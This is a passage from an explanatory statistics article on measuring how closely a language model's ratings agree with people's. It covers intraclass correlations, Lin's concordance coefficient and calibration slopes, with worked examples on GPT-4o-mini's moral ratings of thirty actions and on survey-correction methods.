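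| | People and Model D | People and Model D, lowered |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between items | 4.67 | 4.67 |
| Variance between raters | 0 | 1 |
| Residual variance | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Consistency ICC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Agreement ICC | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.94 | 0.94 |

A constant shift between the two sets of ratings lowers the agreement form of the intraclass correlation but not the consistency form. The consistency form differs from Pearson's r because it falls when one rater's scores are more spread out than the other's. It reaches 1 only if one set of ratings equals the other plus a constant, while r reaches 1 whenever the paired ratings lie on a rising straight line.

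Statistical software usually works from the mean squares directly:

ICC(C,1) = (MS_items − MS_residual) / (MS_items + (k − 1)MS_residual)

ICC(A,1) = (MS_items − MS_residual) / (MS_items + (k − 1)MS_residual + (k/n)(MS_raters − MS_residual))

These labels, with C for consistency and A for agreement, come from *Forming Inferences About Some Intraclass Correlation Coefficients* (McGraw and Wong, 1996). Many papers still use the older names ICC(3,1) and ICC(2,1) from *Intraclass Correlations* (Shrout and Fleiss, 1979).

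### When consistency is enough

Statisticians have disagreed about whether the consistency form should count as a measure of reliability. J. J. Bartko argued in 1976 that it is never appropriate for raters. Shrout and Fleiss thought this too strict. They replied that if a single judge rates everything and the researcher only correlates the ratings with another variable, the judge's overall harshness does not affect the result.

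The same reasoning applies to a model. Suppose a researcher uses a model's badness ratings to test whether people gossip more about worse actions. If the model rates every action one point too low, the correlation with gossip doesn't change. But suppose people rate half of the actions and the model rates the other half. When the researcher pools the ratings, the difference in level will look like a difference between the actions, so this design needs the agreement form of the intraclass correlation.

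A second distinction is between random raters, who are a sample from a larger pool to which the result should apply, and fixed raters, who are the only ones of interest. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, point out that the formulas are the same for both and only the interpretation changes. GPT-4o-mini isn't a random draw from a population of models, so its ICC with people applies only to GPT-4o-mini.

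### Single ratings and averages

Each form also has an averaged version, written ICC(C,k) or ICC(A,k), for the reliability of the mean of all k raters. It divides the error by the number of raters:

ICC(A,k) = items / (items + (raters + residual)/k)

For people and the lowered Model D, this gives 0.86, compared with 0.76 for the single version.

The same data can give very different coefficients depending on the form of intraclass correlation chosen. Shrout and Fleiss calculated six forms from one small set of ratings, in which four judges rated six targets. The one-way form in the table below is for studies where different judges rate each target, so it can't separate a judge's harshness from other error.

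| | Single rating | Average of four |
|---|---|---|
| One-way | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Agreement | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Consistency | 0.71 | 0.91 |

If the same four judges rated every target, the one-way figures would be a mistake because they understate the reliability. But "ICC = 0.91", reported without the form, could be correct, and so could 0.29, depending on how the researcher planned to use the ratings. Many papers leave the form out. *A critical analysis of test-retest reliability in instrument validation studies*, a systematic review of questionnaires for cancer patients in palliative care, covered 29 studies with continuous scores. According to the review, 18 of them used a correlation without an ICC, and none of those that used the ICC correctly stated which version it was.

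The average of many raters can be highly reliable even when individual raters are not. Shrout and Fleiss describe a study of interpersonal warmth in which the average of 30 observers had a reliability of 0.90, while a single observer's reliability was below 0.30. The researcher correctly reported the reliability of the average but drew conclusions about single observers. For *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)*, a set of recordings that listeners rated, reliability is 0.75 for a single rater and 0.99 for the average.

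A comparison between a model and people should normally use the single version, because nobody plans to average the model's rating with the human mean. However, the human ratings being compared are already averages. Germans Trias' *Agreement assessment* (2025), a set of slides from a Spanish medical research institute, warns that using the mean of repeated measurements artificially raises concordance, unless people will use the mean in practice. Item means are reasonable if the question is about average opinion, but a coefficient calculated from them doesn't describe how closely the model agrees with an individual person.

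The simple table also assumes that every rater rates every item. Large crowd studies often break this assumption. Mickelberg and colleagues, for example, gave each person 40 of 160 statements. *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, by ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, covers such incomplete designs. Averaging the crowd's ratings for each item first avoids the problem but loses the information about individual raters.

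### Lin's concordance coefficient

On a scatter plot of a model's ratings against people's, perfect agreement puts every point on the 45-degree line through the origin. The Pearson correlation measures how close the points are to some straight line, whatever its slope and height. The CCC, which Lin (1989) proposed in *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility*, measures how close they are to the 45-degree line. Penn State's *Concordance Correlation Coefficient for Measuring Agreement*, a page from a statistics course, gives a formula that in the present notation is

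CCC = 2·cov / (s_m² + s_h² + (m̄ − h̄)²)

where cov is the covariance of the two sets of ratings, equal to r·s_m·s_h. Dividing the top and bottom by s_m·s_h separates the correlation from a penalty, which VSNi, the company behind the statistics program Genstat, writes as

CCC = r × C_b, with C_b = 2 / (v + 1/v + u²)

Here v is the ratio of the two spreads, and u is the level difference divided by √(s_m·s_h). If the levels and spreads both match, v = 1, u = 0, and there is no penalty.

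The concordance coefficient penalizes excess spread only mildly. If the means are equal, the coefficient is 97% of the correlation when a model's ratings are 1.3 times as spread out as people's, and 80% when they are twice as spread out. The penalty for a difference in means depends on how much the ratings vary across the items. A one-point difference multiplies r by 0.67 if both spreads are 1 point, but by 0.95 if both are 3 points.

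The CCC and the ICC are close relatives. With two raters, and variances that divide by n − 1, the ICC formulas reduce to

ICC(C,1) = 2·cov / (s_m² + s_h²)

ICC(A,1) = 2·cov / (s_m² + s_h² + (m̄ − h̄)² − s²/n)

where s is the standard deviation of the differences, as in the limits of agreement. The agreement ICC therefore differs from the CCC only by the term s²/n, an allowance for the gap between the averages that chance would produce. With many items this term disappears, so there is little reason to report both coefficients.

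A third way of writing the CCC makes it easier to interpret:

CCC = 1 − (mean squared difference) / (s_m² + s_h² + (m̄ − h̄)²)

If we compute the variances by dividing by n, the denominator is the mean squared difference we would expect after shuffling the model's ratings at random among the items. The CCC thus compares the actual disagreement with the disagreement expected from this shuffling.

Quadratic weighted kappa, a common measure in automated essay scoring, applies the same formula to whole-number scores. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 65 studies in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*. They took this kappa from 38 studies and used a correlation instead for 22. Three studies used an ICC. Essay scoring studies therefore often report a measure of absolute agreement, which comparisons of moral ratings usually lack.

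The CCC has its own weakness, which is that it penalizes exaggeration too lightly. In the table of Models A, B and C at the start, Model B rated every action twice as far from zero as people did, and Model C used the people's four ratings but assigned them to the wrong actions. Both have a CCC of 0.80, although B's mean squared difference is 2.5 and C's is 1. B's wider spread increases the mean squared difference, but it also increases the denominator of the CCC, which offsets part of the penalty.

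### The thirty actions

The item means that Schröder and colleagues published for people and GPT-4o-mini have mean squares of 22.83 between items, 0.33 between raters and 0.51 for the residual. The coefficients follow from these figures:

| | Value |
|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.991 |
| Consistency ICC, single | 0.957 |
| Agreement ICC, single | 0.957 |
| Agreement ICC, averaged | 0.978 |
| CCC (0.991 × 0.964) | 0.956 |

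The difference in spread accounted for 78% of the mean squared difference, but it lowers the coefficient by less than 4%. Someone who switched from r to an agreement ICC to detect the model's tendency toward extreme ratings would hardly notice it.

Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating the single-rating forms side by side, because a gap between them indicates a systematic error and nearly equal values indicate none. The forms are nearly equal here. As a check, Liljequist and colleagues suggest an F-test, which divides MS_raters by MS_residual and should give about 1 if there is no systematic error. It gives 0.66 for the thirty actions, which also indicates no systematic error. But F is 117 for the bad actions alone and 37 for the good ones, so there are systematic errors in both groups, which the test on the full set misses because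 they cancel.

The high coefficient comes largely from the range of the actions. If we shuffled the model's ratings among the thirty actions, the expected mean squared difference would be 22.6, because many of the new pairs would match an atrocity with a kindness. The actual figure of 1.00 is only 4% of that. Within each clump the comparison is much harder:

| | All 30 | 14 bad | 16 good |
|---|---|---|---|
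| Pearson correlation | 0.99 | 0.56 | −0.09 |
| Consistency ICC | 0.96 | 0.35 | −0.09 |
| Agreement ICC | 0.96 | 0.06 | −0.03 |
| CCC | 0.96 | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| Mean squared difference | 1.00 | 1.38 | 0.68 |

The model's ratings are closer to people's on the good actions than on the full set, but the agreement ICC falls from 0.96 on the full set to about zero on the good actions. An ICC is a ratio with the variance between items in both its numerator and its denominator, so a wide range of items inflates it, much as it inflates r.

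Agreement well above the near-zero values was possible. Judging by the spread across respondents, a second sample of 187 people from the same source should have an agreement ICC with the first of about 0.91 on the bad actions, 0.89 on the good ones, and 0.998 on all thirty. The 0.957 looks less impressive beside 0.998, though few people would see much difference between the two without knowing the errors in points.

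Individuals agree much less. If we picked one person at random for each action, the coefficient between that person's rating and the model's would be about 0.86 over the thirty actions. Between two randomly chosen people, it would be about 0.77. As with the limits of agreement, the model agrees with a person better than a second person does.

### "Good" and "excellent"

Papers often describe an ICC with a verbal label. Koo and Li call values below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and above 0.9 excellent. They recommend applying these labels to the 95% confidence interval rather than the estimate. For GPT-4o-mini, the usual formula gives an interval from 0.91 to 0.98, so its agreement with people is excellent even at the lower bound.

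Other scales use the same words differently. *Intra- and Interday Reliability of Spine Rasterstereography*, a study of back measurements, follows a textbook by Rosner in which "excellent" begins at 0.75. The Bangla speech paper also starts "excellent" at 0.75, but wrongly attributes its scale to Koo and Li. For the CCC, MedCalc lists the labels McBride suggested in 2005, which are poor below 0.90, moderate from 0.90 to 0.95, substantial from 0.95 to 0.99, and almost perfect above 0.99. A coefficient of 0.80 can therefore be called good, excellent or poor, depending on the scale.

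Changing the cutoffs wouldn't solve the problem. If all thirty of GPT-4o-mini's ratings were another full point lower, ignoring the limits of the scale, its agreement ICC would be 0.91, which Koo and Li still classify as excellent. The imaginary rater who only sorts the actions into good (3) and bad (−3) has a CCC of 0.990, just above McBride's cutoff for "almost perfect".

Koo and Li, more careful than many who cite them, write that no standard values for acceptable reliability exist, that a low ICC can come from a lack of variety among the subjects, and that a study should include at least 30 varied subjects. In a clinic, the variety depends largely on which patients come in, so a coefficient from a typical sample at least describes typical use. In a study of moral judgment, the researcher writes or selects the actions. Adding a few atrocities and heroic rescues will raise the ICC without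 making the model any better at judging the cases in between.

### Agreement coefficients in studies of grading

Two studies from 2026 report both an agreement ICC between models and people and the average gap between their scores. In both studies, the raters graded the quality of texts rather than the morality of actions.

Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, tested ways of getting office workers at the clothing company Gap to use AI. GPT-4o-mini graded the documents they wrote, on scales with a maximum of 20 or 22 points. Trained people scored a sample to check these grades, and 61 documents received two complete human grades. The model's grades averaged 15.6 points and the human grades averaged 10.7. The rank correlation between them was 0.79 for one task and 0.58 for the other. The agreement ICC was 0.56, which is less likely than the 0.79 correlation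 to make a reader think the model's grades matched the human ones.

Farach and colleagues describe the ICC as a two-way ICC for agreement but don't state whether it is for a single rater or an average of raters. If it is for the average of two raters, the single-rater ICC would be only about 0.39. The human graders had an ICC of 0.47 with one another, so some of the disagreement probably comes from an ambiguous grading guide.

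The experiment needed only to compare two groups of workers, and a grader that is equally generous to both doesn't bias that comparison. Farach and colleagues found no significant difference in the grader's generosity between the groups, but with 61 documents, this is fairly weak evidence that there was none.

They also compared GPT-4o-mini's grades with those of the larger GPT-4o on 176 documents. Both r and the agreement ICC were 0.92. The two models' average grades differed by only 0.34 points, but their grades for the same document differed by 1.81 points on average. When two graders' scores have the same level and spread, the ICC is nearly equal to r, and neither coefficient shows how many points apart the grades are.

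The second study, *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), varied the items as well. Twelve graduate students and six models scored 150 items, 25 from each of six test sets, on three scales. The single-rating agreement ICC between the students' average and the models' average was 0.853 on a scale from 0 to 5, 0.840 from 0 to 100, and 0.805 from 0 to 10. The choice of scale thus changed the agreement somewhat for the same items.

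The students' reliability was 0.957 on the 0-to-5 scale. This seems to be the ICC for their averaged ratings, since Li and colleagues present it as the reliability of the panel. If so, the ICC for a single student is about 0.65, and 0.957 and 0.853 are different kinds of ICC. Averaging also helped the models. The best single model, GPT-4o, reached 0.816 with the students' average, less than the six models together.

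The results for the separate test sets, also rated from 0 to 5, show how poorly an ICC can reflect the size of the gap between students and models. The gap is the average absolute difference between their mean ratings, as a share of the scale.

| Test set | What raters scored | Agreement ICC | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 10.2% |
| MoralChoice | Responses to moral dilemmas | 0.891 | 9.5% |
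| ToxiGen | Toxicity of a text | 0.862 | 13.0% |
| SummEval | Summaries of articles | 0.582 | 10.0% |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness of answers | 0.565 | 15.7% |
| MT-Bench | Answers to general requests | 0.517 | 8.5% |

MT-Bench has the smallest gap and the lowest ICC. ToxiGen's gap is 50% larger, but its ICC is 0.862. Li and colleagues explain that the average gap can be small even when a model's scores don't reflect the differences between items. The range of the items probably matters too, since a set that mixes harmless and hateful texts produces scores all along the scale, while answers to ordinary requests may nearly all be fairly good.

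MoralChoice comes closest to moral judgment. Its items describe a dilemma and a possible response, such as refusing to kill a wounded enemy fighter. But the instructions were to rate the quality of the response, including the coherence of its reasoning and its depth of understanding, so the ICC of 0.891 doesn't measure agreement about how wrong an act is. That ICC also comes from only 25 items and 12 graduate students.

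## Calibration slope and intercept

If a model exaggerates in a regular way, a researcher who knows the pattern can undo it. The simplest description of the pattern is a straight line that predicts people's average rating of an action from the model's rating:

predicted human rating = a + b × model's rating

The calibration intercept a and slope b come from fitting the line human rating = a + b × model rating to actions that both people and the model have rated. The fit uses least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared prediction errors. Perfect calibration means a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, so that the model's own rating is the best straight-line prediction of the human rating. A slope below 1 means the model's ratings are too extreme and need to be moved closer together, while a slope above 1 means they need to be spread out.

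Both numbers follow from the averages, the spreads across items and the correlation:

b = r × (s_h / s_m) and a = h̄ − b × m̄

If r is 1, the slope is the ratio of the spread of the human ratings to the spread of the model's, which can be any positive number. A correlation near 1 is therefore compatible with any positive slope, as the invented Models A, B and C in the first table show.

| | Correlation | Slope | Intercept |
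|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (one point too low) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Model B (twice as spread out) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Model C (actions in the wrong order) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

Model C's ratings are exactly as spread out as people's, but its slope is below 1 because it misplaces some actions. Predictions based on its high and low ratings should therefore be closer to the average human rating. By Cronbach's rule about judges, ratings are too extreme when they are more spread out than the model's ability to tell actions apart justifies. By the same rule, a model with r = 0.5 and half the human spread has a slope of 1, although its ratings are a poor guide to any one action.

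The intercept is the predicted human rating of an action that the model rates 0, so it depends on how the scale is numbered and is easy to misread. In the thirty-action data it is 0.19 on the scale from −4 to 4, but it would be 1.40 if the same scale were numbered from 1 to 9. The slope and the level difference would not change.

### A check on medical predictions

The statistician David Cox proposed a check of this kind in 1958 for forecasts of yes-or-no events, and medical researchers now use it to test formulas that predict a patient's risk. They use the logarithm of the odds instead of the risk itself, but interpret the slope in the same way. *External validation of clinical prediction models* gives 1 as the ideal slope and treats lower values as a sign that predictions are too extreme. *Risk prediction models for selection of lung cancer screening candidates* explains that a slope below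 1 means predictions are too low for low-risk people and too high for high-risk people.

*Development and validation of a proposed rule for estimating central venous pressure* is a closer parallel to ratings on a scale. It predicts the pressure in the large veins near the heart, and it regresses 177 observed pressures on the predicted ones. The planned analysis sensibly included the mean difference as well as the slope and intercept, because the calibration slope, despite its name, can be perfect when predictions are consistently too high or too low. Model A, for example, has a perfect slope but rates everything a point too low. In *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration*, Stevens and Poppe (2018) found that 30 of 40 papers that used the slope explicitly interpreted it as a measure of calibration.

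Models' moral choices can also be too extreme. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares the probability a model gives each option in a dilemma with the proportion of people who choose it. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models and OpenAI's GPT models agreed with people comparatively often, but they were overconfident. On a measure of how often choices are nearly evenly divided, people scored 0.6 and these models scored 0.2 or less.

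### The line for the thirty actions

For GPT-4o-mini and the people whom Schröder and colleagues recruited, the line is

predicted human rating = 0.19 + 0.76 × model's rating

The 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from 0.72 to 0.80, so the model's ratings are clearly too extreme. Putting each rating into the formula gives a corrected rating, as in these examples:

| Action | People | Model | Corrected | Remaining gap |
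|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaking a baby until it nearly died | −3.49 | −4.00 | −2.84 | 0.65 |
| Executing surrendering troops | −2.49 | −4.00 | −2.84 | −0.35 |
| Closing the elevator on a neighbor | −2.36 | −3.47 | −2.44 | −0.08 |
| Refusing a job with an arms maker | 2.40 | 3.86 | 3.12 | 0.72 |
| Paying debts before buying things | 2.56 | 3.70 | 2.99 | 0.43 |
| Housing a sick sister's children | 3.40 | 3.89 | 3.14 | −0.26 |

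The correction lowers the mean squared difference from 1.00 to 0.15. The remaining gaps have a standard deviation of about 0.40, so about 95% of them should fall within 0.8 points of zero. All thirty do, and the arms job has the largest gap. GPT-4o-mini's ratings differed from people's by more than half a point on 24 actions before the correction and on seven after it. The correlation stays at 0.991 because a linear correction with a positive slope can't change it.

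### Two regressions, two questions

A researcher could also run the regression the other way and predict the model's ratings from people's. For the thirty actions this gives

predicted model rating = −0.24 + 1.29 × human rating

This slope is smaller than 1/0.76, or about 1.32, because the two regressions minimize different errors. The first minimizes errors in predicting the human ratings, and the second minimizes errors in predicting the model's ratings. Each slope contains a factor of r, so their product is r² rather than 1.

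The first regression predicts people's rating of an action from the model's rating, so it is the one to use for correcting the model's ratings. The second predicts the model's rating from people's. It shows how much the model's ratings exaggerate the differences between actions, since two actions a point apart in people's ratings are about 1.3 points apart in the model's.

The choice makes little difference when r = 0.99, but it can matter a lot when the correlation is lower. Among the 14 bad actions, where r is 0.56, the first slope is 1.59 and the second is 0.20. Someone who inverted the second line to correct the model's ratings would multiply the differences between them by 5.0 instead of 1.59. For Model C, both slopes are 0.8, so each set of ratings looks too extreme as a prediction of the other.

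Inverting the second line is still useful for comparing groups. The first regression shrinks uncertain predictions toward the average, which reduces the error for a typical item but can also shrink differences between groups. *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (2025) addresses this problem in estimates of wealth from satellite images. These estimates follow the line "prediction = k × truth + m" with k below 1, so the estimated effect of an aid program on wealth is only k times the true effect. Fitting that line to places with known wealth and inverting it removes the shrinkage if the relation is linear. A psychologist who uses model ratings to estimate how much worse people find harm than deceit on average has a similar problem.

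### Noise in the model's ratings

When human averages are regressed on the model's ratings, chance variation in the human averages scatters the points around the line but doesn't change its expected slope. Chance variation in the model's ratings flattens the line, so the expected slope is the true slope multiplied by the reliability of the model's averages. This reliability has the same formula as that of human averages, with repeated runs in place of raters.

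If a model's true mean ratings match people's exactly, and the variance is 1 both across items and between repeated runs on the same item, the slope from single answers would be about 0.5. The model would then look twice as extreme as people. Averaging ten answers per item would raise the slope to about 0.91.

Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, derive the same factor for experiments in which a model stands in for human participants. In one simulation with deliberately heavy noise, the true effect was 0.30, and the corrected estimate averaged 0.02 with one answer per participant and 0.28 with 200. They suggest that five to ten answers will often be enough in practice.

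*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) reports a real case in which GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, classified how strongly Federal Reserve policymakers leaned toward fighting inflation. The slope relating this stance to changes in consumer prices was 0.048 with the model's labels and 0.086 with the correct ones. The smaller slope was still highly significant, so a significance test would not have revealed the underestimate.

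Across the thirty actions, noise makes up about 0.1% of the variance in GPT-4o-mini's averages, so it can't explain the slope of 0.76. Among the 16 good actions, though, noise makes up roughly 40% of the variance, and nearly all of that noise comes from one outlying answer about the coat.

More runs are the simplest remedy. Deming regression is another. It allows for noise in both sets of ratings, given δ, the noise variance in the human averages divided by the noise variance in the model's. With c for the covariance r·s_h·s_m, its slope is

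b = [s_h² − δ·s_m² + √((s_h² − δ·s_m²)² + 4δ·c²)] / (2c)

With equal noise (δ = 1), Deming regression gives a slope of 0.763 for the thirty actions, between the 0.758 of the first regression and the 0.772 from inverting the second. But it treats all scatter around the line as noise, and most of the scatter here is real disagreement about particular actions. It is also the wrong method for correcting new ratings that are as noisy as the old ones, because noisy ratings should be pulled closer to the mean, as the flatter slope of ordinary regression does.

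### Testing the line on other actions

The figure of 0.40 comes from the same thirty actions used to fit the line, so it somewhat overstates how well the correction works. Least squares also guarantees that the corrected ratings have a slope of exactly 1 and an intercept of exactly 0 on those actions, however inaccurate the model is. Medical prediction formulas have the same problem. In *Development and validation of a predictive model for chronic pain*, the slope was 1.00 among the patients used to build the formula and 0.76 among other patients.

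The remedy is to fit the line to some items and measure the errors on the rest. With few items, researchers often leave one out, fit the line to the others, predict the missing one, and repeat this for every item. In *Clinical and Echocardiographic Determinants of Moderate Heart Failure in Children*, this lowered the slope from 1.005 to 0.846. For the thirty actions, it raises the typical error only from 0.40 to 0.41, because fitting a line means estimating just two numbers. The test also has to exclude any rated examples used in the prompt.

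Leaving out one action is an easy test because the other 29 include many similar ones. A line fitted only to the bad actions would predict an average human rating of 9.3 for the good ones, though the scale's maximum is 4, and a line fitted only to the good actions would predict 3.7 for the bad ones.

The reworded actions are a fairer test of whether the correction carries over. Applying the line from the original wording to GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the reworded actions reduces its typical error from 3.0 points to 2.3, which is still more than five times as large as on the original wording. Giving every reworded action the average human rating, 0.34, would give a typical error of only 1.3 points. The best slope for the reworded actions is 0.19 rather than 0.76, because the model's ratings often didn't reflect the change in meaning, which made its extreme ratings much less reliable.

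### What a straight line cannot repair

The model gave −4.00 to shaking the baby, executing the troops and eating pizza off a dead body. Any formula that uses only the model's rating gives all three the same corrected rating, here −2.84, although people's ratings range from −2.49 to −3.49. The line also can't produce a corrected rating below −2.84 or above 3.22 from this model's ratings, so it now understates people's condemnation of the worst acts.

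The single slope of 0.76 describes neither group of actions. The slope is 1.59 among the bad actions and −0.10 among the good ones, so the model's ratings of bad actions need spreading out rather than pulling together. As in the Bland–Altman plot, the pooled slope mostly reflects the distance between the two groups. A researcher could use only the sign of each model rating and give every bad action −2.75 and every good one 2.99, the human averages for the two groups. The remaining standard deviation would be 0.38, slightly lower than with the line, and the typical error is still slightly smaller when each action is left out in turn. GPT-4o-mini's finer distinctions therefore add nothing useful after correction.

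The thirty actions also provide no evidence about the middle of the scale. The model rated none of them between −3.47 and 2.96, so a corrected rating for a mildly rude act would depend entirely on the assumption that the relationship is linear across that gap.

A model's errors may also depend on something other than its rating. Kirgis found that models were too severe about violations of care and too lenient about disloyalty. If a model gives a cruel remark and a disloyal one the same rating, a single line shifts both equally, so it can't correct both errors. A separate line for each kind of violation could help, but each line needs enough human ratings. In an experiment by Farach and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini graded office documents generously, and a new intercept would lower those grades. But the grades for one task also rose with document length (rank correlation 0.65). If human graders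 care less about length, no correction based on the grade alone will remove the advantage of long documents.

Even small errors of this kind can distort later analyses. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation in which a model's labels were 90% accurate but biased a regression estimate by about 30%.

### Correcting a survey with a few human answers

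Several recent studies use a small human sample to correct a much larger set of simulated answers. Hullman and colleagues call this statistical calibration. One version fits a line like the one above and applies it to the model's average. Another, prediction-powered inference, starts from the human average and adjusts it:

estimate = human average + λ × (model's average for everyone − model's average for the people sampled)

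Suppose 100 people rate an action −2.0 on average. The model's predictions of their answers average −3.0, and its predictions for 10,000 others average −2.9. With λ = 0.3, the estimate is −2.0 + 0.3 × 0.1 = −1.97. The model's ratings are a point too low, but this error affects both of its averages and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The estimate uses only the remaining difference of 0.1, which suggests that the 100 people were slightly harsher than the rest.

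The best λ is close to a calibration slope calculated across the people answering one question, rather than across actions. If the model can't predict which people will give higher answers, λ is about zero and the estimate is just the human average. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, found that the best λ was exactly zero for 26 of 68 questions in one survey and 40 of 133 in another. Using the method on every question lowered the mean squared error by only 3.6% and 1.5%. Assigning more people to the questions that the model predicted badly, and fewer to the others, raised these reductions to 11.4% and 10.5%.

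*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used four fairly small models to simulate answers to questions about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. The uncorrected estimates were off by 35% to 86% on average, depending on how the models were prompted or trained. Correcting them with 100 human answers per question reduced the errors to between 3% and 5%. Most of that improvement must come from the human answers, since the average λ was between 0.05 and 0.3. A better measure of the model's contribution is the number of extra people it was worth, which was between 1 and 14 for every 100. When λ was fixed at 1, which gave the model's answers full weight, the combined estimates were less precise than the human answers alone.

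Moral judgments gave a similar result. In *The Mixed Subjects Design*, Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) treat human answers as the gold standard and a model's predictions as extra, possibly useful evidence. According to Hullman and colleagues, Broska's team combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones. The combined data gave estimates at most as precise as those from 11,275 human decisions alone.

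Correction can make a good simulation worse. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, drew 74 people from a South Korean survey in which 1,466 respondents rated the accuracy of COVID-19 claims from 1 to 4. In the full survey, true claims averaged 3.13 and false ones 2.04. The most biased simulation gave 3.45 and 1.77, and correction moved it to 3.08 and 2.12. Another simulation nearly matched the survey at 3.13 and 2.02, but correction moved it to 3.07 and 2.11. The two corrected results were nearly the same, probably because the 74 people's averages differed slightly from the full survey's.

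Persson and colleagues also corrected across items, as in the thirty-action example, but with far more human data. They used old experiments in which the website Upworthy showed visitors different headlines for the same article. In 417 of these, one headline was a question and the other wasn't. Question headlines lowered the click rate by 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini's predictions, averaged over ten runs, implied a drop of 0.045 points, or 39% of the real effect. A linear correction tested on held-out experiments raised the predicted drop to 0.056 points, still significantly too small. Two more flexible methods raised it to 0.079 and 0.072 points, which is only about two thirds of the real effect. Persson and colleagues say that these methods close the gap, and the remaining difference is within sampling error.

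### The people behind the correction

A correction moves a model's ratings toward those of the people whose ratings were used to fit it. The line for the thirty actions makes GPT-4o-mini's ratings resemble those of the Americans on Prolific who rated the original wording, about half of the 374 participants. If these raters were half a point harsher than the general population on every action, the intercept would be half a point too low. Testing the line on held-out actions wouldn't reveal the error, because the same people rated those actions.

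Prediction-powered inference has the same limit. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that the method's correction removes a model's bias because the human and simulated samples represent the same population. Doctors routinely treat corrections as local. In *External validation of a paediatric Smart triage model*, researchers adjusted the intercept of a triage formula for sick children to fit two Kenyan hospitals, and nobody would expect the new intercept to suit every other hospital.

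A correction based on a sample that represents the whole population may still not suit each group within it. In the diet survey, a single correction reduced Krsteski and colleagues' error for men from 13.9% to 8.7% but raised the error for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. They warn that sparse or unrepresentative human data can pull estimates toward the majority's answers. Hullman and colleagues describe a method for convenience samples that combines the correction with weights for over- or underrepresented groups. The method is valid if either the weights or the model of people's answers is right, but a researcher still needs to know how the sample differs from the population.

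## Why a correlation cannot tell crowd from population references

Suppose a model rates every action exactly as a crowd of paid online raters does on average, and that a random sample of the population would rate every action 0.5 points higher, meaning more favorably, on the scale from −4 to 4. The model's correlation with each reference is 1, because adding a constant to every rating leaves r unchanged. The mean difference, model minus people, is 0 against the crowd and −0.5 against the population. Readers who saw only the two correlations could not detect this difference.

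Half a point can change which view seems to have a majority. If the crowd's ratings of an action follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.8 points, half of those ratings are above the midpoint. The population average is 0.5, which is 0.5/1.8 = 0.28 standard deviations above the midpoint, so about 61% of the population's ratings are above it. Someone relying on the model's rating would think the public was evenly divided, when about three people in five lean toward approval. The same half point matters less for an action that nearly everyone condemns. If the crowd's average is −3, the share of ratings above the midpoint rises only from about 5% in the crowd to 8% in the population.

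### Gaps that vary from action to action

A real gap between crowd and population would hardly be the same for every action. Let c, p and m stand for the item means of the crowd, the population and the model, and suppose that

p = c + 0.5 + e

where e varies across actions with a standard deviation of 0.5 and is unrelated to c. For about 95% of actions, the population's rating is then between 0.5 points lower and 1.5 points higher than the crowd's. If the crowd's item means have a standard deviation of 2.9, as in the thirty-action data, the correlation between the two human groups is

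r_cp = 2.9 / √(2.9² + 0.5²) = 0.985

So two groups can differ by more than a point on some actions and still correlate almost perfectly.

Now take a model that correlates 0.95 with the crowd. To find its possible correlations with the population, put all three sets of ratings in standard units, by subtracting each set's average and dividing by its spread. The model's ratings and the population's can then each be split into a part that follows the crowd and a leftover part:

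m = r_mc·c + √(1 − r_mc²)·u

p = r_cp·c + √(1 − r_cp²)·v

The leftovers u and v have a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation with c. Multiplying the two lines and averaging over the actions gives

r_mp = r_mc·r_cp + r_uv·√((1 − r_mc²)(1 − r_cp²))

The correlation between the leftovers, r_uv, can be anything from −1 to 1. With r_mc = 0.95 and r_cp = 0.985, the first term is 0.936 and the square root is 0.054, so the model's correlation with the population must lie between about 0.88 and 0.99.

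Where the model's correlation with the population falls in this range depends on whether the model and the population depart from the crowd in the same direction. If the population is more conservative than the crowd and the model is more liberal, r_uv is negative and the correlation is near the lower end. If r_uv is above about 0.26, the model correlates better with the population than with the crowd. Converting the ratings to standard units removed the half-point gap in level, so the range would be the same if the population rated everything two points higher.

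The range is this narrow only because the actions' ratings differ so much. Among actions whose crowd means have a standard deviation of 0.5, the same variation in the gap lowers r_cp to 0.71. A model that correlates at 0.95 with the crowd on those actions could correlate anywhere from 0.45 to 0.89 with the population. Using actions with more similar ratings makes a correlation more sensitive to differences in how the two references order the actions, but it still doesn't detect a difference in their overall level.

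A correlation also does not detect differences in spread. Raters who click at random on this scale average 0, so if 14% of a crowd did this, every item mean would be 14% closer to zero than the mean of the attentive raters. The two sets of means would still correlate perfectly. A model that matched the attentive raters exactly would have a calibration slope of 0.86 against the crowd, and its ratings would look too extreme.

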